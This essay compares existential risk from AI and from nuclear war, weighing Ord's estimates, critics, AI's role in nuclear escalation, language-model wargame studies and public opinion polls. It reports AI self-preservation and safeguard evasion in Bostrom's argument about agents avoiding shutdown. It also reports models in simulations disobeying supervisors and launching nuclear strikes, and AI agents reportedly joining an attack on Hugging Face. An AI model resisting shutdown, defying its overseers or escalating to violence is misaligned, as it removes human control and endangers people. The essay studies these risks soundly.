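Rapid progress also improves defences against pandemics. Before COVID-19, vaccines usually took many years to develop, but several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year. Ord is also hopeful about better air filtration and about genetic sequencing that can detect unfamiliar germs. Both could work against many pathogens without giving attackers anything useful. This is partly why he calls the change in pandemic risk mixed.

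AI differs from nuclear weapons mainly in that it might act against the people trying to control it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that almost any final aim would give a capable AI agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve the aim. Such an agent might also look for gaps in its safeguards, a problem engineers don't face when guarding against nuclear accidents caused by faults or human mistakes. Deterrence might not work on the agent either, since it may have nothing it fears to lose.

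This argument applies better to agents than to language models in general. Ord pointed out in 2024 that language models are not inherently agents, so the older scenario his book focused on does not apply to them directly. He called this "a big deal", but he also expected people to turn the models into powerful agents, as companies have since done.

### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make preventing extinction from AI a priority, along with other "societal-scale risks", for which it gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

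The signatories placed AI alongside nuclear war without ranking it higher. They used the word "extinction" only for AI and called pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale" risks, so they did not have to take a view on whether a nuclear war could kill everyone. Someone who thinks nuclear war is much more likely than an AI catastrophe could consistently sign the statement. It gives no probability or date, does not explain how AI might cause extinction, and proposes no policy for preventing it. It also does not mention the possibility that AI could help cause a pandemic or a nuclear war.

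These omissions made it easier for people who disagreed about the details to sign. The statement is good evidence that many leading researchers took the risk of extinction seriously, but not of how large they thought it was. Company heads may also have had a commercial interest in making their products sound powerful, though this would not explain why Hinton signed, since he had just left Google so that he could speak freely.

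Ord thinks that existential risk from AI went from a speculative academic concern to a major topic in global governance in 2023. That year the Elders, a group of former world leaders, said that the pace of AI progress was an existential threat without proper regulation.

### How strong is the evidence about AI?

Ord himself wrote that the evidence and arguments about AI are "far from watertight". James Fodor's *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that Ord dramatically overestimated the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. Fodor estimated the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century at 1 in 2,000 and the extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 500,000. His AI figure is 200 times lower than Ord's and half of Ord's estimate for nuclear war, so replacing Ord's AI figure with Fodor's would rank nuclear war above AI.

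Fodor considered only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, and he said his estimates "should not be taken very seriously". But he was responding directly to Ord's arguments, and the gap between their estimates is far larger than the factor of three that Ord allowed for.

Aird's database also lists estimates of AI risk well above Ord's, some as high as 50%, and others between his and Fodor's. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, the median participant gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 1% chance that nuclear wars would. That is a ratio of five to one, compared with Ord's hundred to one. Aird warns that many of the people making these estimates had probably seen each other's, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated that failure to align AI reduces the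 expected value of the future by about 10%, but said, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

Nobody has observed a nuclear war that caused extinction either, but the weapons exist, their effects on two cities are known, and historians can study the crises in which governments nearly used them. Critics can also accuse Ord of a double standard. He gave nuclear war a low estimate partly because no one had found a scientific pathway from it to extinction, yet no one has demonstrated such a pathway for AI. His defenders can reply that an AI agent more capable than people might find a method people had not thought of, whereas smoke and radiation cannot adapt. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that someone will build such an agent and that it will turn against us, which Fodor thinks unlikely.

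In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incidents like this weaken the objection that loss of control is purely hypothetical, but they do not show that AI could end humanity. They also do not settle whether extinction is the right measure or how to assess the indirect effects of nuclear war.

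### Is extinction the right measure?

Parfit seems to have been right about what most people think. The Psychologist reports a study in which researchers gave 1,251 members of the British public five variations on his comparison. In the first, the catastrophe killed 80% of people instead of 99%, and fewer than a quarter of respondents thought the step from there to extinction was the greater difference. Most still ranked extinction as the worst outcome.

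A majority can be wrong about ethics. Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, so they count all the happy lives that extinction would prevent. Others care little about the sum of happiness but would regret the loss of future science, art and progress towards a just world. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen describes another view, that humanity is worth preserving as something valuable that already exists. He also notes that not everyone is sure human extinction would be regrettable.

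A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that Ord does not adequately explain why people alive today should make sacrifices for people who may never exist. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to merely possible people can still regard extinction as terrible, because it would kill everyone now alive. But they would have no reason to consider it vastly worse than a war that killed nearly everyone.

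How much this disagreement matters depends on the estimate of AI risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that nuclear war has a 30% chance of occurring this century and would kill 500 million people. The expected toll would then be 150 million deaths. The table compares this with the expected toll from an AI catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people.

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Expected deaths from AI | Larger danger, counting only deaths |
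| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 (Ord) | 800 million | AI |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | Nuclear war |
| 1 in 2,000 (Fodor) | 4 million | Nuclear war |

With Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI, AI is the greater risk even for someone who cares only about people now alive. At 1 in 100, someone who counts only deaths would rank nuclear war first, but someone who also counts future generations would rank AI first, since 1 in 100 is still ten times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. Ord wrote that for practical purposes 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 might not be so far apart, because either would make AI a key global priority. The difference matters more to someone who does not share his moral view.

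### The indirect effects of nuclear war

In *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* (2020), Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, agrees that a war with current arsenals is very unlikely to cause extinction directly, but points out that future arsenals could be much larger. If the United States and China spent as large a share of their economies on the military as the United States did in the 1950s, and put half of that spending into nuclear weapons, each could build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles. Over a decade or so, warheads could number in the millions, compared with about 70,000 at the Cold War peak. An all-out war might also involve biological weapons designed to cause pandemics, and the combination could be far deadlier than nuclear weapons alone.

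In a later online discussion, Shulman argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A nuclear war could disrupt defences against disease just as states released their biological weapons. It could also end the international cooperation needed to manage other dangers, or determine who builds the most powerful AI. If a war destroyed much of Russia and the NATO countries and left China dominant, Shulman thinks a permanent dictatorship supported by AI would become considerably more likely. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* adds that survivors might permanently lose industrial technology, which could itself be an existential catastrophe, but considers this fairly unlikely.

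A critic in the discussion with Shulman objected that people tend to turn to poorly understood indirect effects once the better-understood effects prove small. There is little research on how likely these indirect effects are, and anyone worried about them could try to influence AI directly. Shulman thinks concern for future generations favours work on AI, and he considers Ord's estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war too high.

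Even so, a small indirect effect could outweigh the direct one. If nuclear war had a 30% chance of happening and raised the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 12%, it would add 0.6 percentage points to the total risk. That is six times Ord's estimate for nuclear war, though still far below his estimate for AI. Nuclear war could also reduce the risk from AI, because a war that destroyed chip factories would delay advanced AI and might give survivors more time to make it safe.

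## The view that AI and nuclear weapons form a single danger

Shulman was concerned with how a nuclear war might affect AI. Other writers worry more that AI might cause a nuclear war. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems could cause one while people remain nominally in charge. Slovic helped run the research-grant experiment on psychic numbing, and Herbert Lin studies cyber policy and security at Stanford University.

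Slovic and Lin wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2026, shortly after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. They reply that an AI system could help cause a nuclear war by giving frightened leaders information that is false, misleading or too plentiful to digest. It would not need to be superintelligent, launch a weapon, recommend a strike or mean any harm. If they are right, asking whether AI or nuclear war is the greater threat is partly a mistake, because some of the nuclear risk comes from AI.

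Part of their argument rests on a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about an invented ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a major city that would end it sooner and spare American troops. The strike was supported by 31.6% of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% of those told it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, apparently because the smaller strike looked moderate next to the larger one.

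Participants had explicit casualty figures, so Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate AI cannot by itself make leaders give those deaths enough weight. The result also suggests that planning software could make nuclear use more likely just by adding a worse option to the list. But the experiment did not involve AI, and people answering a survey have no advisers and nothing at stake. The experiment is good evidence of a weakness in human judgement but only indirect evidence about AI.

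### The Chinese ship

Two weeks earlier, CNN had reported a real mistake of the kind Slovic and Lin describe. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a report circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

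Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding in the standard format of an intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

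One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That claim goes far beyond the evidence. Extinction would have required China to answer the boarding with force and both governments then to keep escalating. The story also depends on anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

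Still, the case shows how a chatbot's mistake can take on the authority of an official document. Like Petrov's false alarm, it can be seen as a safeguard that worked or, because the check came only shortly before the operation, as luck.

The ship incident involved no American nuclear forces, but Hirsh (2025) writes in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that nuclear and conventional decisions are becoming harder to keep apart. One reason is a Pentagon project called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to interpret the data. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that one of the project's five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command and control.

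### How AI could raise the chance of nuclear war

Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* describes several ways that "narrow" AI, which performs specific tasks, could lead to nuclear war. In the most familiar, a government lets a machine decide when to launch, and the machine launches when people would not have wanted it to. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, called Perimeter, in the 1980s to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Slovic and Lin worry about cases in which a person still makes the decision, but AI changes what that person knows or how long they have to think.

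Early warning is one place where this could happen. Satellites and radars are used to detect missiles, and software must distinguish these from everything else that is hot or moving fast. AI systems learn such distinctions from examples, but nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to rely heavily on simulations. Current systems can also fail badly when a situation differs from their training examples. A simulation might leave out something like the sunlight on clouds that caused a false alarm in the Soviet satellite system in 1983.

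Even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. If the chance of a surprise attack were 0.1% a year and the system gave one false alarm every 25 years (4% a year), it would produce about 40 false alarms for every real one. An officer who believed an alarm because the system had been right almost every day would very probably be wrong.

False warnings can also come from exercises. In November 1979, the headquarters of North American air defence mistakenly sent out a recorded attack scenario as a real warning. Checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical modern version. One AI assistant summarizes an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing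 to propose an urgent response. If the exercise label gets lost, an officer may mistake the three consistent reports for three separate confirmations. The article does not describe any exercise in which this has happened.

Such errors are more dangerous when people readily believe the machine. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite conflicting evidence. Petrov doubted his warning system, but an officer who had heard for years that AI was better than people at recognizing missiles might find that harder. Some commanders seem to want more such advice. Futurism reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Politico she had heard commanders ask for help applying the results of war games during a crisis.

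People also defer more when they have little time to check. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and detection and communication take up some of that time. AI could analyse the data faster and give leaders more time to think. But if it also speeds up each side's forces, leaders may feel they have to keep pace.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in "left of launch" operations, which try to disable an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground, with AI helping to predict a launch. A leader would then have to act on a forecast instead of on a missile already on radar. An enemy who expected such an attack would have a reason to fire sooner.

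False information could reach leaders from outside the military as well. Weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake, a realistic video made with AI, showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Another in 2023 convinced some people that Putin had announced full mobilization. Neither changed the course of the war. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* summarizes a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Erin Dumbacher, who fears that a deepfake could convince a nuclear-armed leader that an enemy was about to strike. Officials would probably expose it, but perhaps not within the few minutes available.

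The last mechanism could be dangerous even if AI never made a mistake. A state that can retaliate after any attack has less need to launch in a hurry, so nuclear powers hide some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, warned that AI might make these weapons easier to find. Geist explained in a World Economic Forum article (2018) that a system that pieced together drone footage, satellite data and social media posts might lead a country to believe it could lose its whole force in a first strike. That country might respond by building more weapons, keeping more on alert or planning to fire at the first warning.

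Fear of such a system could have this effect even if the system did not work. A successful first strike would be very hard. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers would have only a 36% chance of destroying all 20, if the chances were independent. They might not be, since one breakthrough in tracking could expose many launchers at once. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists expects progress in tracking to threaten stability in the coming years, but considers AI that guides decisions about escalation or launch a more distant prospect.

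### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders may come to rely on AI in a crisis, so researchers have had language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states to try to find out what AI would advise.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024 with five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model played all the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 turns. The leaders could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. Another model described the consequences. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five models tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed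 their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is a more detailed study. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models received only verbal descriptions of the 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline. To simulate accidents, the program had a small chance each turn of replacing a model's action with a more aggressive one.

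Payne reports that 95% of the games reached tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear weapons fired on the battlefield. The table shows each model's results as a share of the 14 sides it played.

| Model | Reached or passed tactical nuclear use | Reached or passed a threat of strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
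| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it rarely went as far as tactical nuclear use and never won against another model. With a deadline, it went beyond that level in every game and won 75% of them. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

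The headline figure of 95% may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action at or above level 450 of his scale as tactical use, but these actions include the threat of a strategic strike (850) and a final warning (950), neither of which requires firing a weapon.

Models reached all-out war three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. The other two cases were accidents, in which GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and the program replaced it with all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and that they occurred only after a game had reached the nuclear levels.

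The instructions also encouraged aggression. In one scenario, a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again and that he must press his advantage, and the models were told that one of the two leaders was unpredictable. A model that follows such instructions may be playing a role, in which case its choices are weak evidence of how it would advise a real president.

The games are even weaker evidence of how real governments would behave, because nobody dies in them and the models don't answer to voters, generals or allies. Real leaders have avoided nuclear use in every crisis since 1945. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

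To learn how AI advice would affect officials, researchers would need to compare human teams that received it with teams that did not. Payne cites a more limited 2024 comparison, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior. GPT-5.2 also behaved differently under deadlines, though Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. A military that tested an AI adviser only in calm conditions could badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis.

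### RAND's study of extinction

A war that AI helped to start would not necessarily kill everyone. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether it could. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than "AI doom". His team nevertheless tried to disprove its starting hypothesis that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

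The RAND researchers considered three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering, which here means altering the climate to make the Earth uninhabitable. For each one, they asked what an AI system would have to do to kill everyone and whether people could survive it. They analysed the scenarios on paper, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls them war games.

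They concluded that even launching every nuclear warhead in the world would probably not cause human extinction, because people are so numerous and live in so many places. This conclusion depends on how severe a nuclear winter would be, and it doesn't cover whether AI might start a war that killed hundreds of millions.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that humans who lost control of an AI system would probably never regain it, so the system could take even billions of years to kill the survivors. This is a good reason not to treat each scenario as a single event. But in the Observatory's version, extinction is likely because the loss of control is permanent, and nuclear weapons are only one possible tool.

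RAND's nuclear finding limits how much Slovic and Lin's argument can change Ord's ranking. If AI doubled the existential risk from nuclear war, Ord's estimate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, which is still one-fiftieth of his 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. The doubling would matter much more to someone who counts deaths. In the earlier invented example of a 30% chance of a war that kills 500 million people, doubling the chance would add 150 million expected deaths.

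### Whether AI could make nuclear war less likely

Peter W. Singer, who writes about the future of warfare, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. Researchers at RAND reached a similar conclusion in November 2025, after examining six ways AI could lead to a major war. They thought these were unlikely to cause one directly, because leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight adds protection.

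Slovic and Lin could accept much of this, since they also expect people to make the fatal mistake. The disagreement is whether the old restraints would keep working. Leaders can manage a crisis only if they have a roughly accurate picture of it and some time to think, and AI could deprive them of both.

AI could also help them get both. Software that quickly compared satellite warnings with radar data might expose a false alarm like the one in 1983. AI can translate messages between governments and help detect forged videos. It can also search satellite images for new silos and launchers, which is more useful now that the inspections and data exchanges under New START have ended. Geist and Lohn acknowledged in 2018 that better monitoring could prevent governments from misreading each other.

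But software that can count mobile launchers can also help to target them, and a government cannot easily prove that it is only counting. People may also trust an improved warning system too much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has one false alarm a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a launch. AI reduces the alarms to one every ten years, but officers trust the new system so much that each alarm has a 1 in 50 chance of leading to a launch. The yearly risk has doubled, from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the chance per alarm had risen only to 1 in 500, the yearly risk would have fallen to 0.02%.

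Outsiders lack the data to tell which case is closer to the truth. Recent examples of harm are clearer than those of benefit, but this is partly because false alarms that software prevents are rarely reported.

### Promises of human control

Governments have mostly responded by promising that a human will make the final decision. In its 2022 defence strategy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Futurism, a senior Trump administration official said in 2025 that the administration also supported human control. Russia has made no comparable pledge.

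No treaty makes these political promises binding. In its defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress declared a related principle as policy, without imposing a ban, that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on nuclear launches by systems without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

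The agreement between Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and intelligence that inform it. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico in 2025 that, as far as his organization could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to remove barriers to AI across the military and make it available to about 3 million people. Dumbacher wants humans to keep control of early warning as well, at least until engineers can stop AI systems from inventing facts.

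A government would also struggle to check whether a rival was keeping its promise. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons its warheads gave off. As Fujimoto and Benz note, no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will behave safely. Having a human in the loop also doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch a mistake. In the case of the Chinese ship, a person entered the data and circulated the report, and other people launched aircraft before anyone checked where the report had come from.

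## Is the public still worried about nuclear war?

Grego and Moniz claimed that people have lost interest in nuclear weapons, based largely on what politicians hear from voters. Opinion polls test this more directly, but their results depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

In March 2026, eight in ten Americans told Gallup that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was a "very important" goal of US foreign policy, according to Semafor's *Americans see thwarting nuclear weapons as top US priority* (2026). Only preventing terrorism scored higher. But few Americans bring up war when the question doesn't mention it. Gallup also regularly asks them to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in the results that Gallup (2026) published that July, no more than 5% in any recent month had named war or the fear of war in general.

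### Why people leave nuclear war out

In a 1986 study, Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick asked Americans who had not chosen nuclear war as the most important danger facing the country to explain why. The most common explanation, according to *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022), was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment, inflation or budget cuts were a problem "here and now".

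An open-ended question about the most important problem does not measure salience alone, because some people who leave out nuclear war have thought of it and decided that it can wait.

More direct evidence that nuclear war was seldom on people's minds comes from *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), which reviewed more than 50 studies, most of them American. People typically reported fear, terror and worry when asked how they felt about nuclear war. But most did not think about it often, and most did nothing about it beyond telling pollsters that they supported a nuclear freeze. In one Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and most Americans thought they would probably not survive one.

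Students behaved similarly. Rendall describes a survey at the University of New Hampshire in which 44% put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50% or higher. More than half were involved in some social or political cause, but only 12% in anything directly related to nuclear war. All this was in the 1980s, which people now remember as a time when everyone was thinking about the bomb.

### The most important problem since 1982

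Gallup's open question is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The table shows some of the answers between 1982 and 1991, from Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*. Respondents could name more than one problem.

| Date of poll | Unemployment | Fear of war, nuclear war or international tensions |
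| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1982 | 61% | 3% |
| April 1983 | 54% | 11% |
| October 1983 | 41% | 14% |
| February 1984 | 29% | 11% |
| January 1985 | 20% | 27% |
| July 1986 | 23% | 22% |
| April 1987 | 13% | 23% |
| September 1988 | 9% | 5% |
| November 1989 | 3% | 1% |
| March 1991 | 8% | 2% |

In October 1982, four months after the huge antinuclear march in New York, only 3% of Americans named war or international tensions, so the march is a poor guide to what most people had on their minds. Fear of war became a more common answer as unemployment fell, which fits the explanation that Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick heard. By January 1985 it was the most common answer.

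The figures overstate how many people were thinking of nuclear war, because the category includes all international tensions. In a Gallup poll from January 1986, 30% named some international problem, but only 11% named the threat of nuclear war or the arms race, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

*The Day After* appeared on American television in November 1983, between two of the polls in the table, and the share naming war was slightly lower in February than in October. Fiske's review suggests that the film's effect had faded by then. After the broadcast, people thought more about nuclear war whether or not they had watched the film, apparently because of the publicity, but this lasted only several weeks. Studies also repeatedly found that the film had not changed people's views on nuclear policy.

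The fall from 23% to 5% between April 1987 and September 1988 came before the Cold War ended, when the world still had nearly as many warheads as ever. But Reagan and Gorbachev had signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. Americans seem to have been responding to relations between the two governments rather than to the number of weapons.

In April 1998, the month before India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, only 4% of 1,007 American adults named any international issue, according to Gallup (1998).

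Salience is still low by this measure, despite Russia's threats over Ukraine and the war with Iran. In Gallup's 2026 polls, up to 8% of Americans named war in the Middle East, and some may have been thinking of Iran's nuclear programme. But even including everyone who named war in general, the total never passed 13%, about half the 1985 figure. Between 25% and 30% named the government or poor leadership.

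The pattern extends beyond the United States. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the most common concerns.

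### Which dangers people think could end humanity

Nuclear war ranks much higher when pollsters ask specifically about human extinction. The British company YouGov has repeatedly asked people to choose the most likely from a list of possible causes. The table compares its results with those of a survey that had no list.

| Country and date | Method | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
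| Britain, 2016 | List | 38% | 31% | – |
| Britain, January 2022 | List | 43% | 42% | – |
| Britain, after the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | List | 61% | 41% | – |
| Britain, 2023 | List | 55% | 38% | 17% |
| Britain, July–August 2024 | No list | 42% | 58% | 9% |
| United States, August 2025 | List | 55% | 34% | 16% |

Someone who considers human extinction almost impossible can still choose nuclear war from such a list as the most likely cause, so the choice does not show that they expect a nuclear war. In the 2016 poll, YouGov also found that only 2% of respondents thought humanity would die out within 100 years, and 30% thought it never would.

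But events clearly affect the answers. The share of Britons choosing nuclear war rose by 18 points between YouGov's poll of 21–23 January 2022 and its next one, taken after Russia had invaded Ukraine, while the shares choosing other causes hardly changed. The increase also lasted longer than the effect of *The Day After*, since the figure was still 55% in 2023.

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports the survey that gave people no list to choose from. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They weighted the answers to match the adult population. The 42% figure for nuclear war includes other weapons of mass destruction but leaves out people who simply wrote "war". With those people included, 75% named some kind of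 war or weapon of mass destruction.

Nuclear war comes readily to mind for people who are thinking about extinction, even though few mention it among their country's problems. AI comes to mind less readily. In 2023, 17% of Britons chose it from YouGov's list, but only 9% named it unprompted a year later. Nearly everyone in the later survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two on average. That should have made the unprompted figure higher, as it did for climate change. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find extinction from AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or may worry about looking silly if they bring it up.

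In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult US citizens to select up to three causes from a list as "the most likely to cause human extinction". AI came fifth, behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. Nuclear war was unusual in that Democrats and Republicans chose it at nearly the same rate, 56% and 55%. For climate change, the figures were 56% and 12%.

AI also came fifth in an earlier American poll. On 7–11 April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how concerned they were about each of nine possible causes of the end of the human race. Of these respondents, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons and 46% about AI. The figure for AI is much higher than the 16% who picked it as a likely cause in 2025, partly because respondents in 2023 could express concern about every item.

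Early in the 2023 poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race. Only 43% were at least somewhat concerned, 23 points fewer than for extinction by nuclear weapons. Anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons should also fear extinction in general, so the gap suggests that some respondents became concerned only when the poll mentioned nuclear weapons. Closed questions can therefore exaggerate how much people worry about nuclear war or AI in ordinary life.

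### Has worry about nuclear war declined?

If closed questions always exaggerate worry by a similar amount, they can still show how it changes over time. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, has asked Americans about North Korea's nuclear programme since 2019. In January of that year, 52% chose one of the two highest levels of concern. The figure was 45% on 18–21 February 2022, just before Russia invaded Ukraine, and 51% a month later. It was also 51% in a poll of 1,133 adults on 19–23 February 2026 (AP-NORC, 2026). In that poll, similar shares were as concerned about Russia's programme (52%) and China's (49%).

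These polls are about other countries' nuclear programmes, so they measure fear of nuclear war only roughly. They start long after the Cold War, so they leave open whether people worry less than they did in 1983. But they show no sign that worry has faded in recent years.

In a November 2025 YouGov poll, 46% of Americans thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, while 37% thought it was not very likely or not at all likely. Most were worried about experiencing one themselves. In the 1980s, according to Fiske, the average American thought nuclear war was fairly unlikely in the next ten years.

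Some people also expect nuclear weapons to be used in other countries' wars. Politico and the pollster Public First surveyed the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany on 6–9 February 2026, according to Politis' *Politico Poll*. The Root's *Are We Actually Headed Toward World War 3?* reports that about one in three people thought it likely or very likely that someone would use a nuclear weapon in a war. The Greek newspaper To Vima places this fear in the next few years and reports that 46% of Americans and 43% of Britons expected a world war by 2031.

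In a TIME poll nearly a year after Reagan took office, 63% of Americans saw a real chance of a nuclear war somewhere in the world within five years. The lower figure from 2026, one in three, doesn't necessarily mean that people have become much calmer, because someone who puts the probability at 10% could reasonably call it a real chance without calling it likely.

Most of these polls come from Western countries, but Russians have been worried too. Rendall cites a 2019 survey in which more than half of Russians reported some concern about nuclear war. In 2018, 75% said a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would lead to human extinction.

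### Worry about AI is catching up

Each year the polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries how real a threat various events pose in the next twelve months. In its 2022 survey of 32,507 adults in 33 countries, the greatest perceived threat was a nuclear, biological or chemical attack somewhere in the world, according to Ipsos' *Nuclear, biological or chemical attack now seen as top threat facing the world*.

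By 2025, disinformation and hacking had overtaken a nuclear, biological or chemical attack as perceived threats, according to Ipsos (2025). In its survey, 77% considered each of the two a real threat, while the share for such an attack stayed at 72% from a year earlier. The share who feared that an AI-based defence system would break free of human control and threaten humanity rose from 60% to 62%. For the 2024 results, Ipsos (2024) interviewed 22,989 adults under 75 online in 30 countries between 20 September and 4 October.

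In November 2026, Ipsos (2026) reported that the AI figure had risen again, to 66%, and called this one of the fastest-growing fears in the survey. Its summary does not include a new figure for a nuclear, biological or chemical attack, but it can be at most 77%, the figure for disinformation, which topped the list. If it stayed at 72%, the gap between the two fears has halved in two years, from 12 points to 6.

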